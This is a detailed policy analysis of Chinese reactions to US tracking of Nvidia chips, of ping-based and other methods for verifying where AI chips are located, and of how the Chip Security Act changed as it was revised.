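| 15 August | China Daily | Trackers | News report quoting experts |
| 15 August | Zeng Yan, for Xinhua | Trackers and proposed mandates | Commentary |

State media work under the Communist Party's direction, so their commentary indicates what the leadership is willing to let them say. But it does not commit the government to a position, and some of it is less authoritative than it seems.

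In the People's Daily piece "Nvidia, how can I trust you?", Meng told the company to produce "convincing security proofs", according to Reuters' *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*. The China Media Project pointed out that the piece never appeared in the printed paper, though many outlets treated it as a warning from the Communist Party's main newspaper. Meng, an editor on the commentary page, had posted it on WeChat with a chatty video, and did not use the title that the paper reserves for statements of the leadership's consensus. The China Media Project saw the post as an attempt to make Nvidia squirm.

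### Statements on the trackers

The ministry's public briefings add nothing to its reply to Reuters. Neither *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 13, 2025* (2025) nor *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Remarks on August 14, 2025* (2025), both from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, includes a question about trackers.

The ministry had already commented on the prosecution whose court papers mention a search for trackers. On 7 August its spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused the United States of using trade and technology as weapons against China and told it to protect the lawful rights of Chinese nationals, according to CGTN's *China opposes U.S. politicizing, weaponizing of trade, tech issues* (2025). He was objecting to the export controls themselves, and a government that considers the controls illegitimate has little reason to debate whether trackers are a fair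 way to enforce them.

The press went further. *US tracking device claims under lens* (Ma, 2025), in the state-run China Daily, quoted Xiang Ligang, the head of a telecoms industry association, who said the tracking would deepen Chinese companies' distrust of firms such as Nvidia. He thought customers in other countries might abandon American products too. *America turns chip trade into a surveillance game* (Zeng, 2025), the Xinhua commentary, presented the trackers, the Chip Security Act and the H20 affair as parts of one American policy.

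### Statements on the proposed mandates

The clearest official reference to compulsory tracking in 2025 is in the regulator's summons, which cites it as a reason to question Nvidia. Reuters reported in its tracker story that China had criticised the tracking proposal, but did not identify the statement. Zeng attacked the proposal openly and warned that it could allow remote shutdown without the user's consent. Global Times traced the shutdown idea to Foster, who wanted to stop chips without an export licence from starting up.

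Official comments in 2026 dealt with export controls more broadly. On 4 June, He Yongqian, a commerce ministry spokesperson, accused the United States of abusing them and disrupting global supply chains, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. abuse of export controls* (2026). The spokesperson was responding to a question about American efforts to close "regulatory loopholes", four days after BIS restated that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries need licences. In July, Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesperson, called for cooperation and opposed the "weaponisation" of technology. Neither addressed the Chip Security Act in these remarks, though the same objection would apply to it.

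### The Chinese argument about trust

State media argue, roughly, that a buyer cannot see everything an advanced chip does, and so has to trust its manufacturer and the government that can give the manufacturer orders. The American government has hidden devices in commercial shipments, sometimes perhaps without the manufacturer's knowledge. Its lawmakers are openly debating compulsory tracking, and at least one wants a way to stop chips from working. The state media conclude that such a government cannot credibly assure anyone that the chips contain nothing else.

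*警惕!芯片安装“后门”,招数不少* (马 and 武, 2025), a Global Times feature from about 12 August, quoted Liu Xinran, a researcher at Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications. Liu said that Nvidia keeps most of the H20's design and the code of its essential software secret, so buyers and other outsiders could not quickly verify the company's denial. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, said American intelligence agencies could add a backdoor without a manufacturer's cooperation.

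In a state television report summarised by 經濟通, a financial news service, cybersecurity expert Yan Huaizhi compared a chip with a backdoor to a smart lock whose seller has kept a hidden electronic key. The seller could open the door unnoticed or lock the owner out.

The argument is strongest when it points out that Nvidia's denial covers only Nvidia's own products. If agents can add a device to a server on its way to the customer, a Chinese buyer has good reason to inspect the server even with an assurance from Nvidia.

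### What the trackers reveal about the chips

The trackers do not show that the chips contain anything hidden. Even the smaller ones inside the 2024 Dell servers would be evidence only that something was added to the server, not of how Nvidia designed the chips.

The trackers reportedly went only into suspicious shipments, which would not include H20s that a Chinese company bought openly under an American licence. The reports are therefore much better evidence of how the United States treats suspected smuggling than of how it treats lawful sales.

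The trackers may even be weak evidence that the chips have no secret location function. If American investigators could already locate any Nvidia chip remotely, they would have little need to hide a battery-powered device in a carton. The proposals in Congress to require location verification for chips suggest the same. However, an intelligence agency might keep such a capability from export investigators or refuse to let them reveal it in court.

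None of the public allegations in July and August identified a backdoor in an H20. The regulator asked Nvidia for material but published no technical findings with the summons. In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), published the next day, Chinese specialists discussed what would happen if the risks proved real. The Sun Malaysia's *Nvidia H20 chips face security concerns in China, says state media* reports that Yuyuan Tantian, the account linked to state television, said a hardware backdoor could allow remote shutdown. Global Times also described what would be feasible. The examples of attacks in the state television report involved other products, including a Chinese brand of smart television.

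Global Times had one real precedent, the Clipper Chip, which it treated as proof that American agencies had wanted backdoors. Nvidia had cited the same chip as a reason not to build them. Both points are fair, but the Clipper Chip was a publicly announced programme, so it is weak support for a claim about a secret function in a chip thirty years later.

Liu's point about secrecy makes the lack of evidence harder to interpret. A well-hidden backdoor might escape notice for years, so a few weeks without a discovery prove little. But the difficulty of checking the chip would also delay any confirmation of the accusation. China had the chips, skilled laboratories and a strong motive to publish a finding that would have damaged an American company around the world.

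### Purchases of the H20 in 2025

The Chinese government was discouraging purchases of the H20 before the tracker story appeared. On 12 August 2025, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* reported that authorities had sent notices to a range of companies over the previous few weeks. The advice was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state enterprises or private firms. Bloomberg's sources were anonymous. When Reuters asked the foreign ministry about the guidance the next day, Lin replied, "I am not familiar with what you mentioned."

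State media gave consumers similar advice. Yuyuan Tantian wrote on 10 August that the H20 was neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe, and that buyers could choose not to buy it, according to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*. The first two complaints were unrelated to backdoors.

It is hard to tell how much the campaign affected companies' demand for the H20. Nvidia had expected strong sales, and DW cited a Reuters report that the company had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC, in the week of the summons. Two weeks later, a manager at a Chinese distributor told Ma that demand was lower than expected. An engineer at an internet company said security worries had made it less eager to buy. Both spoke anonymously to a state newspaper at a time when praising the H20 would have been unwise.

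Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, gave a different reason for having no plans to buy H20s. It said it already had enough chips and would rely on more efficient software and Chinese-made processors, according to ETO's *NVIDIA's H20s under scrutiny* (2025). This may have been simply a business decision, or a polite way to follow official advice.

### Purchases of the H200 in 2026

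In December 2025, President Trump gave Nvidia permission to sell the more powerful H200 to China, but Beijing was slow to let the chips in. The following May, Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the H200 had produced no revenue there and that the company did not know whether China would allow any imports.

Beijing began to relent in July. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026), a Bloomberg story based on reporting by The Information. Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why. The government was considering allowing fewer than 200,000 in total, while a single large data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

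According to a Korean report, *中, 알리바바·딥시크에 엔비디아 H200 구매 허용 추진* (권, 2026), the same plan would also let companies use the H200 only to train AI models. They would have to use Chinese chips for inference, which means running a finished model to answer users' requests.

*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in mid-July, even though Washington had licensed more buyers. James judged that the first deliveries, in August, came too late for Nvidia because Chinese-made chips had taken over the market. According to AsiaOne, when Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping, it also left further licensed sales out of its forecast.

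### Security, domestic chips or bargaining

Beijing may have restricted Nvidia's chips because it feared backdoors, wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers, or sought leverage over Washington and Nvidia. More than one of these reasons could apply, and there may have been others.

The fear of backdoors best explains why Beijing's 2025 guidance started with official and national security work, which is where a government worried about spying or remote shutdown would start. This fear predated the tracking proposals. In 2024, the Cyber Security Association of China urged a comprehensive review of products from the American chipmaker Intel, citing repeated vulnerabilities, according to Ma.

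Security concerns alone poorly explain Beijing's decision in 2026 to let China's leading AI developers apply for the H200, with reported conditions on quantity and use. The H200 and H20 are both Nvidia Hopper chips, subject to the same American jurisdiction. If officials had been convinced that Washington could switch off one of them, they would have had good reason to keep the other away from those developers. According to The Straits Times, growing demand for computing power had helped change officials' minds. They may have considered the security risk real, but they were prepared to accept it.

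Support for Chinese chips explains more of the pattern. A cap on imports leaves most of the market to domestic suppliers, and a ban on using the H200 for inference guarantees them that work. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) thought Beijing wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while keeping self-sufficiency as its goal. Chinese cities were already aiming for 70% self-sufficiency in AI chips in August 2025, according to a Nikkei Asia headline listed by the Hoover Institution (2025).

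Even the inference rule could have been written by either a security official or an industrial planner, for different reasons. A security official would worry that an outsider who disabled chips used for inference could cut off a service that millions of people were using, whereas disabling chips during training would delay a new model. Inference also handles users' data.

The evidence for bargaining is mostly about timing. The regulator summoned Nvidia two weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales and, as Chen observed in *For Nvidia*, days after trade talks between the United States and China in Stockholm. A regulator might choose that moment to gain leverage, or simply to examine the chip before large numbers arrived. On 21 August, the Financial Times reported that China had turned against the chip after "insulting" remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary. The guidance had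 begun weeks before that article, but the remarks may have hardened it.

Beijing may also have hoped to stop the American tracking proposals before they became law. Bloomberg took this view in a 4 August headline, included in another Hoover Institution news list (2025), and described the meeting with Nvidia as drawing "red lines" on chip tracking. The summons showed Nvidia that it could lose Chinese customers if a tracking law passed, and five days later the company publicly urged Washington to abandon the idea. Nvidia had its own commercial and technical reasons to oppose hardware controls, so its post does not prove that Chinese pressure worked.

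Protecting domestic chipmakers is the best single explanation for the purchasing rules of 2026, and security was probably another reason for keeping the H20 out of sensitive work in 2025. The evidence for bargaining as a motive is weaker, because it depends on coincidences of timing that the other two motives can also explain. Internal Chinese documents might distinguish the three, but the public record cannot, because a government that wanted to favour its own chipmakers would have reason to talk about backdoors whether or not it believed in them.

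## How a chip can be made to prove where it is

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to help confirm their location, but it does not specify a method. The leading candidate is ping-based location verification. A trusted server at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a short message and times the signed reply. The delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

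A satellite receiver like the one in a cargo tracker would work poorly inside a data centre, and people can falsify GPS signals, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains. Timing a reply is harder to fake but much less precise. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published a design for the method in 2024. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* puts the precision of timing methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, against 3 to 100 metres for GPS. An export official mainly needs to know which country a chip is in, and for most countries that precision is enough.

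### The timed exchange

A single check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a new random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The server stops the clock when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance the signal could have covered.

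The signature provides attestation, or proof of the chip's identity. Each chip holds a different secret key, and the server holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but cannot produce one. The challenge has to be new each time, or someone could record an old reply and send it again. The check uses only the server's clock, so it does not depend on the chip reporting the correct time.

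Most AI chips can't carry out the exchange alone. According to an unsigned design document that shares the IAPS report's title, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an ordinary processor in the same server would pass the messages back and forth. That processor should be able to relay the AI chip's signatures but not make them.

The distance limit comes from one formula:

d ≤ v × RTT / 2

Here d is the distance between the chip and the landmark, v is the speed of the signal, and RTT is the round-trip time, which is halved because the signal goes out and back. Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. A round trip of one millisecond therefore means the chip is at most 200,000 × 0.001 / 2 = 100 km from the landmark.

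### A chip declared in Singapore

Suppose an exporter declares that a chip is in Singapore. A landmark server there accepts replies that arrive within 10 milliseconds, which corresponds to a maximum distance of 1,000 km. If the chip's reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is no more than 400 km away.

Suppose someone has moved the chip to Shenzhen, roughly 2,600 km from Singapore. Even over a straight fibre with no equipment along the way, the round trip would take about 26 milliseconds, so the chip cannot meet the limit.

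A chip in Kuala Lumpur could meet the limit, because that city is about 300 km from Singapore. Passing the test therefore shows that the chip is outside China, but it doesn't prove that the chip is at the declared address. The operator would need a tighter limit, more landmarks or an inspector to confirm that.

A slow reply is much weaker evidence than a fast one. Distance sets a minimum delay, but a busy network, an indirect route or an owner who holds the reply back can all add to it, as can many other things. If the chip takes 40 milliseconds to answer, the formula places it only somewhere within 4,000 km of the landmark. It might be in Shenzhen, or it might be across the street from the landmark on a bad connection.

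IAPS illustrated the difference with network measurements between cities. Data takes about 9.3 milliseconds to travel from Tokyo to Osaka and back, so a chip that answers an Osaka landmark in that time must be within 933 km of it, which rules out China. The round trip between Shanghai and Osaka takes about 48.5 milliseconds, which gives a limit of 4,848 km, although the cities are only about 1,400 km apart. A regulator who saw the longer time could conclude only that the chip might be in China.

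### Delays on real networks

Internet traffic rarely takes the shortest path. IAPS traced a message from Moscow to New York that passed through Stockholm, Munich, Stockholm again and Helsinki, and covered 11,050 km instead of 7,500. In its data, the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul.

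The design document suggests that each landmark send about 20 pings and keep the fastest reply, because congestion may delay most of them but is less likely to delay them all. It also recommends comparing results over hours or days before flagging a chip. Repetition does not help when the route itself is long. In that case, the operator needs a landmark closer to the chip, preferably in a data centre with a direct connection to the same internet provider.

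Verifying a chip's location is harder near a restricted country. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 km wide at its narrowest, so a landmark on the Taiwanese side might need replies in under 1.3 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is on the Chinese coast. In Western Europe or South America, far from any restricted country, IAPS thought several landmarks could serve a whole region.

An operator also has to choose which speed of light to use. A calculation based on fibre assumes that no one has a faster connection. Using the speed in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second, removes that assumption, because nothing can travel faster, but it loosens the limit to 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. IAPS's informal tests suggested that with this limit, more than half of the chips that were where they should be might fail to prove that they were nearby. In the Singapore example, ten milliseconds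 would allow 1,500 km instead of 1,000, and Shenzhen would still be too far away.

### Silence and falsification

The check works only when the chip has power and a connection to the landmark, so it can't track a chip in a crate or a warehouse, where the covert trackers were reportedly used. Many data centres also block unexpected messages from outside, so an owner would have to configure the network to let the challenges through. If a chip doesn't respond, the regulator needs another way to find out whether it has failed, is in a deliberately isolated facility, or has been diverted.

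An owner could try to deceive the regulator by manipulating the timing, compromising a landmark or obtaining the chip's secret key. IAPS concluded that timing checks would not always locate chips held by sophisticated opponents. It expected the checks to deter companies that fear being caught and to raise costs for those that don't. It compared them to a spam filter, which is useful even though some spam gets through.

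A central registry of where each chip should be would make deception harder, because anyone faking a chip's location would have to match its declared place day after day, rather than just show it somewhere outside China.

An expert quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* also described systems that keep checking that their neighbours are still present, so someone who wanted to move one machine unnoticed would have to move the whole group. These checks show that the machines are together, but not where they are.

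### The H100 prototype and Nvidia's software

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) reports that a basic version of ping-based verification already works on Nvidia's H100. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* also mentions a demonstration on H100s. This is good evidence that existing chips can perform the exchange, but it does not show how often the check would be wrong across thousands of data centres. Avellar and Grunewald give no error rate for the prototype.

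Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built its own location feature. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Builds Location Verification Tech That Could Help Fight Chip Smuggling*, a Reuters story, described it as software customers could choose to install. It would time communications with servers run by Nvidia and could indicate which country a chip was in. The LexisNexis copy of the story adds that the feature would come first to Blackwell chips, because they have stronger attestation than the older Hopper and Ampere generations. Nvidia was looking at options for the older chips too.

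In its own announcement that month, Nvidia presented the software as a tool for monitoring power use, temperature and faults, and repeated its denial of backdoors and kill switches. It released the finished product in 2026 as Fleet Intelligence. Jensen Huang later told senators that the system was helping to detect smuggling. The service is free. Customers install a small program, called an agent, that reads data from the chips and sends it to Nvidia but can't change the machine's settings. The agent's code is public, so customers can inspect it.

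Fleet Intelligence uses attestation mainly to check that nobody has altered a chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware. The chip signs measurements of its configuration, an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values, and the customer sees a pass or a fail. The check runs daily or on request. In its launch post, Nvidia says customers can view their chips grouped by enrollment site, but it does not mention estimating location from reply times.

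The product has two gaps as an anti-smuggling measure. A smuggler has no reason to install optional software that reports to Nvidia. The service can also monitor Hopper chips but offers attestation only on Blackwell and the newer Vera Rubin generation, so attestation is not available for the H200, the Hopper chip that Nvidia has sold to China under licence.

Fleet Intelligence may still help Nvidia notice when machines enrolled by an apparently honest customer stop reporting. A compulsory check would need something the owner could not leave out, probably in the firmware.

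### What it would cost

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and that the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. The range covers 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, which also reports that the system could be ready in as little as six months.

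Avellar and Grunewald cite the 2024 IAPS report for their figures, but the report's own estimate was lower. It was under $1 million in total to set up the system and maintain it for several years, with several dozen landmark servers at most, each costing $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run. Avellar and Grunewald assume more servers and a higher cost for each.

Either sum is small for the industry. The top figure of $12.5 million is about 0.5% of what Nvidia earned from licensed chip sales to China in one quarter of 2026. But the estimates cover only firmware and servers. Customers would also have to adjust their networks, and someone would have to investigate the chips that failed the location check. If the system covered a million chips and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, investigators would have a thousand false leads.

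### Fingerprints in place of keys

Three technical papers from 2026 propose ways to strengthen parts of the basic design. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) address the risk that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its secret key and use another device to answer in its place. They propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences, which are harder to copy than a stored key.

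The program makes the many small processors inside an AI chip race to update a shared counter. The order in which they reach it varies from chip to chip and serves as a fingerprint. The server sends a number, called a seed, that changes the conditions of the race, so a recorded answer to an earlier seed can't be reused. Before a chip went on sale, someone would run the program with many different seeds and store the results for comparison.

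Tee and Happel tested 24 rented H200s, running each chip ten times with each of two seeds. They used eight of the ten runs as the stored record and tried to identify the chip from the other two. A single run matched the right chip 98.8% of the time. Using the better match of two runs identified the chip every time, but the sample was small and the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

The program's speed is a bigger problem than its accuracy. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, while the trip from Singapore to Shenzhen and back adds only 26 milliseconds. A 1% variation in running time, or 29 milliseconds, could hide that entire delay. Tee and Happel recognise that the timing must be consistent, but they do not report how much it varied in their tests. They also leave open whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel.

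### Topology certificates

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (Alpay and Alpay, 2026) describes a program for a different user, a customer who rents an AI chip over the internet and wants to check what the provider has supplied. The program measures how long each part of the chip takes to reach different regions of memory. The resulting map shows the type of chip and helps identify the individual chip. The program needs neither a manufacturer's key nor special access to the machine.

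To check location, Alpay and Alpay combined this map with reply times from public servers. In the first test they got measurements from 30 servers, but the tightest limit from any of them was 3,168 km. They then compared the results with a list of decoy locations. By the paper's count, the method rejected 9 of 11 decoys, but the results table lists only ten decoys and the true site, Sofia. In the table, the method wrongly accepted one decoy, Reykjavik, which other information about the network then ruled out.

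Using more and closer measuring points made a large difference. With 168 usable probes, the method placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 km of its claimed data centre and rejected all 11 decoys. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so by the formula the chip was at most 79 km away from it. For an older V100 chip, the nearest reliable probe gave a limit of 298 km. The method placed that chip within 270 km of its declared site and again rejected every decoy.

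These are the most useful field measurements in the three papers because they come from real machines on the public internet. They support the case for dense networks of landmarks, but they are weaker evidence of resistance to cheating, since the providers were not trying to deceive anyone. In the B200 test, the timed replies also came from the host computer's network connection, not from a message signed by the chip. Alpay and Alpay bound the timings and the chip's map together in one certificate, but this ties the timings to the chip less closely than having the chip answer the challenge itself. Their perfect score for telling individual chips apart is weaker evidence than it sounds because they compared two different products, while Tee and Happel had the harder task of distinguishing 24 chips of the same model.

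### A 5G radio beside the chip

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a 5G radio in the same package as the AI chip and having it answer through a mobile base station at the approved site. This is meant to keep the most variable part of the signal's journey off the ordinary internet. A licensed phone company, not the chip's owner, would run the base station.

A server has to allow for slow replies from honest chips, so the gap between the fastest and slowest honest replies limits how precisely it can check a chip's location. Every millisecond allowed leaves room for about 100 km of hidden distance. In a simulation of a standard 5G connection, the gap was 39.28 milliseconds, or more than 3,900 km. A faster type of 5G, meant for uses such as remote surgery, reduced it to 2.60 milliseconds, or 260 km. Most of the improvement came from letting the chip transmit every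 1.25 milliseconds instead of every 10.

They then simulated a chip that was in a forbidden place but whose messages reached the approved base station over a long fibre connection. With the faster service, the check rejected every reply once the extra distance reached 300 km. With standard 5G, it rejected only 0.4% of replies at 1,000 km and did not reject all of them until 2,000 km.

Each successful check also gives the chip a short lease to keep working, and the chip stops automatically when the lease runs out. Rajaraman and colleagues chose leases over a permanent lock because a lock would punish honest owners. Their limit rejects about one honest reply in a thousand, so a chip that takes a thousand tests will probably fail at least one. In their simulation, a permanent lock would have disabled 11 of 20 honest chips, but with leases none stopped for longer than one round of checks.

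A chip that stops working unless an outside party keeps approving it has a kill switch, even if the owner knows about it. Chinese state media said they feared something close to this. Ping-based verification does not require a kill switch, because a landmark can report a suspicious result and leave the chip running. But the 2024 IAPS report discussed "region locking", which would disable or slow a chip whose location no one could confirm. A buyer who accepted location checks might reasonably worry that a later update would add region locking.

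No one has built the 5G system. The simulation had one chip per base station, a clear line of sight and no other traffic. It also left out the check of the phone company's records meant to expose a false base station. The design would need a private 5G network at every approved site and new chip packaging, so it could not help with chips already sold.

### CSET's comparison of methods

In its September 2026 study, CSET judged location methods by four criteria: verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It considered physical inspections, inspections by post, video inspections, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip electronically. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the study's three authors, told Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?* that only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. All the other methods failed on security, and some also failed on accuracy or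 verifiability.

Avellar and Grunewald assessed many of the same methods a little more generously:

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets all of CSET's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Ping-based verification | High | Yes |
| Physical inspection | High | Yes |
| Asking owners to send in selected chips | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |

Avellar and Grunewald disagree with CSET mainly about chips sent in for inspection. They propose that BIS pick chips at random and give owners perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or trade office. A chip hidden in another country would be hard to deliver in time. But staff there would need to recognise a substitute chip with a copied serial number, which helps to explain why CSET gave the method a lower score for security.

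To compare the two methods that passed, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and detection rates. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings. This is strong support for using pings as a first screen, because the result held across many sets of assumptions. Pings also become relatively cheaper as the number of chips grows, since one landmark can check many chips while an inspector has to visit each site. The simulations don't show how many diverted chips either method would find in total, however, and they can only include the kinds of cheating their designers thought of.

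CSET concluded that pings would come at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", a more cautious description than either IAPS estimate suggests. It also warned that the method had significant shortcomings that had received too little attention, so it wanted inspectors to follow up the leads that pings produced.

The two methods cover some of each other's weaknesses. An inspector can find out why a chip has stopped responding, which a landmark cannot. Requiring a signed reply can keep an inspector from being fooled by a replica, which may pass a visual check if it has the right label but can't sign a challenge. Avellar and Grunewald cite a 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, in which prosecutors alleged that the defendants had used non-working replicas to stand in for servers already sent to China.

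The studies also differ on who should run the system. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers set up the landmarks, and Nvidia's software already relies on the company's own servers. CSET recommends an independent operator certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. A manufacturer that ran the checks could lose future sales by reporting its own customers' chips.

CSET would also make a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. Without such a body, a landmark might show that a chip was within 400 km of Singapore, but nobody would know whether its current owner was supposed to have it there.

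## The Chip Security Act: the case for a legal mandate and the case against

The Chip Security Act would make some kind of location check compulsory for exported AI chips, which American law does not yet require. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced it on 8 May 2025. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, led the House version. By early December 2026, congressional leaders were preparing to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill to which Congress often attaches other measures.

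The bill became much more flexible as it was revised. Cotton's version required a way to verify each chip's location. The 2026 version requires reliable evidence that nobody has diverted the chip to China or another restricted country, and it lets the Commerce Department accept an inspector's visit or a company's signed statement instead of a signal from the chip.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

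The White House published its AI Action Plan two months after Cotton introduced his bill. The plan recommended that the Commerce Department and White House advisers work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to keep advanced chips out of countries of concern. The plan was a policy statement, so chipmakers had no legal duty to act on it.

Supporters of the bill cite the plan as backing. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, said the bill advances the plan "by implementing location verification". The bill shares the plan's aim but goes much further, requiring by a fixed date a technology that the plan only recommends exploring with industry.

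### From one requirement to a choice of methods

The main provision of the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), as Cotton introduced it, would give the Commerce Secretary 180 days from enactment to require every covered product to have a location verification mechanism before it goes to a foreign country. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical.

The sponsors soon began to loosen this requirement. An NDAA amendment that Huizenga prepared in August 2025 still required location verification but allowed a year to introduce it (House Rules Committee, 2025). Another draft published by the committee listed on-site audits and company certifications as acceptable mechanisms alongside pings.

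On 26 March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a substitute version of the Chip Security Act. The bill's record lists a 42–0 vote, but Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported a voice vote. According to the Congressional Budget Office's cost estimate, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the mechanisms in the committee's version could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers.

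Three months later Huizenga offered the revised scheme as an amendment to the new NDAA. The full text, in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), names the same kinds of mechanism and explains how they would work. Some of its deadlines and exemptions may differ from those in the committee's version.

| | May 2025 bill | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | Advanced chips and computers in listed export-control categories | Similar categories, but only products for data centres |
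| What the check must establish | The product's location | Whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern" |
| Methods that count | Any mechanism that verifies location | On-site audits, company certifications, pings, or others that Commerce finds reliable |
| Who chooses | The Commerce Secretary | The Commerce Secretary, after consulting three other departments and the public |
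| Deadline | 180 days | One year |
| Duty to report | Licence holders must report credible information about diversion or tampering | Commerce may require reports when a check cannot rule out diversion |

The amendment calls the company certifications "attestations." These are periodic statements that all the chips are accounted for, and are unrelated to the attestation a chip performs with its secret key.

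The categories in the 2025 bill depend mainly on performance, so they could include very fast gaming cards as well as data-centre chips. The amendment excludes products that companies do not design or market for data centres, along with ordinary processors and chips that mainly direct network traffic. It also places no duties on factories that make chips to another company's design, so the burden would fall on designers such as Nvidia and AMD rather than on their manufacturer, TSMC.

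Both texts cover exports to every foreign country, including allies to which exporters may not need a licence to ship. Neither covers chips already abroad unless someone re-exports them or transfers them within a country, so hundreds of thousands of older chips could stay outside the scheme indefinitely.

### What counts as diversion

A "destination of concern" is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country the Commerce Secretary adds. The amendment's test is therefore easier to pass than the 2025 bill's. Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Singapore, and the buyer moves it to Kuala Lumpur. Under the 2025 bill, an exporter who learned of the move would have to report it, because the chip was no longer at the location in the licence application. Under the amendment, the check would only have to show that the chip was not in a destination of concern.

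The easier test suits ping-based location verification, which can often rule out China but cannot confirm an address. However, the test misses some early warnings. Smugglers commonly move servers through Southeast Asia first, so an unexplained transfer from Singapore to Malaysia might be the first sign of smuggling.

Even a chip in China may be there lawfully, under licence, so officials would also need a record of which chip belonged to which buyer.

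### Who chooses the method

Under the amendment, the Commerce Secretary would start studying the options with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy on the day the law took effect. The results would go to Congress within 210 days, a proposed rule would follow by day 270, and a final rule would be due within a year. If the president signed the law on 31 December 2026, those deadlines would fall on 29 July, 27 September and 31 December 2027. That would leave about three months to collect public comments, revise the rule and issue it, which is quick for a technical regulation. The original 180 days would have run out on 29 June, before the first report was due under the new timetable.

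The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, an American cloud company and a Malaysian reseller might each order a hundred servers for a data centre in Kuala Lumpur. Commerce could accept periodic certifications from the cloud company, provided it kept continuous control over the operation, repair and disposal of its chips. The reseller could certify its own stock only if the Secretary judged it reliable. Otherwise it would probably face audits or pings.

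This puts the heavier checks roughly where prosecutors have found the smuggling. Certification is still the weakest of the listed methods because it relies on the honesty of the company that signs. An American headquarters does not guarantee that honesty. A week before the committee vote, prosecutors indicted a co-founder of Super Micro over alleged diversion to China, according to Bloomberg Government.

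The amendment's effect would depend heavily on how Commerce used its discretion. The Secretary could require pings in every country with a smuggling problem, or could require only paperwork. The Secretary could also waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness. A casual waiver would be difficult, because the Secretary would first have to find that the checks conflicted with national security interests and that other export-control powers had failed to deal with rival foreign chips. Congress would also get thirty days' notice and a detailed numerical justification.

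### The duty to report diversion

The 2025 bill would require export licence holders to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been the target of tampering. The amendment lets Commerce decide whether to require reports, but the trigger could be broader. Commerce may require a report whenever a check fails to confirm that a chip has not gone to a restricted country.

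If chips in a Thai data centre stop answering pings, the exporter has no credible information that anyone has moved them, so the 2025 reporting duty might not apply. Under a rule based on the amendment, the lack of response could be enough to require a report. The owner would first have a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism, so a broken network cable would not necessarily lead to a report.

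Supporters say companies would hold the location data and the government would hear about a chip only when there is evidence of diversion. The reporting clause of the 2025 bill fits that description fairly well. Another clause, in both texts, contradicts it by letting Commerce verify where exported chips are and keep its own record of each chip's location and current user. The amendment would let officials demand information for that record from anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or guarding the chips.

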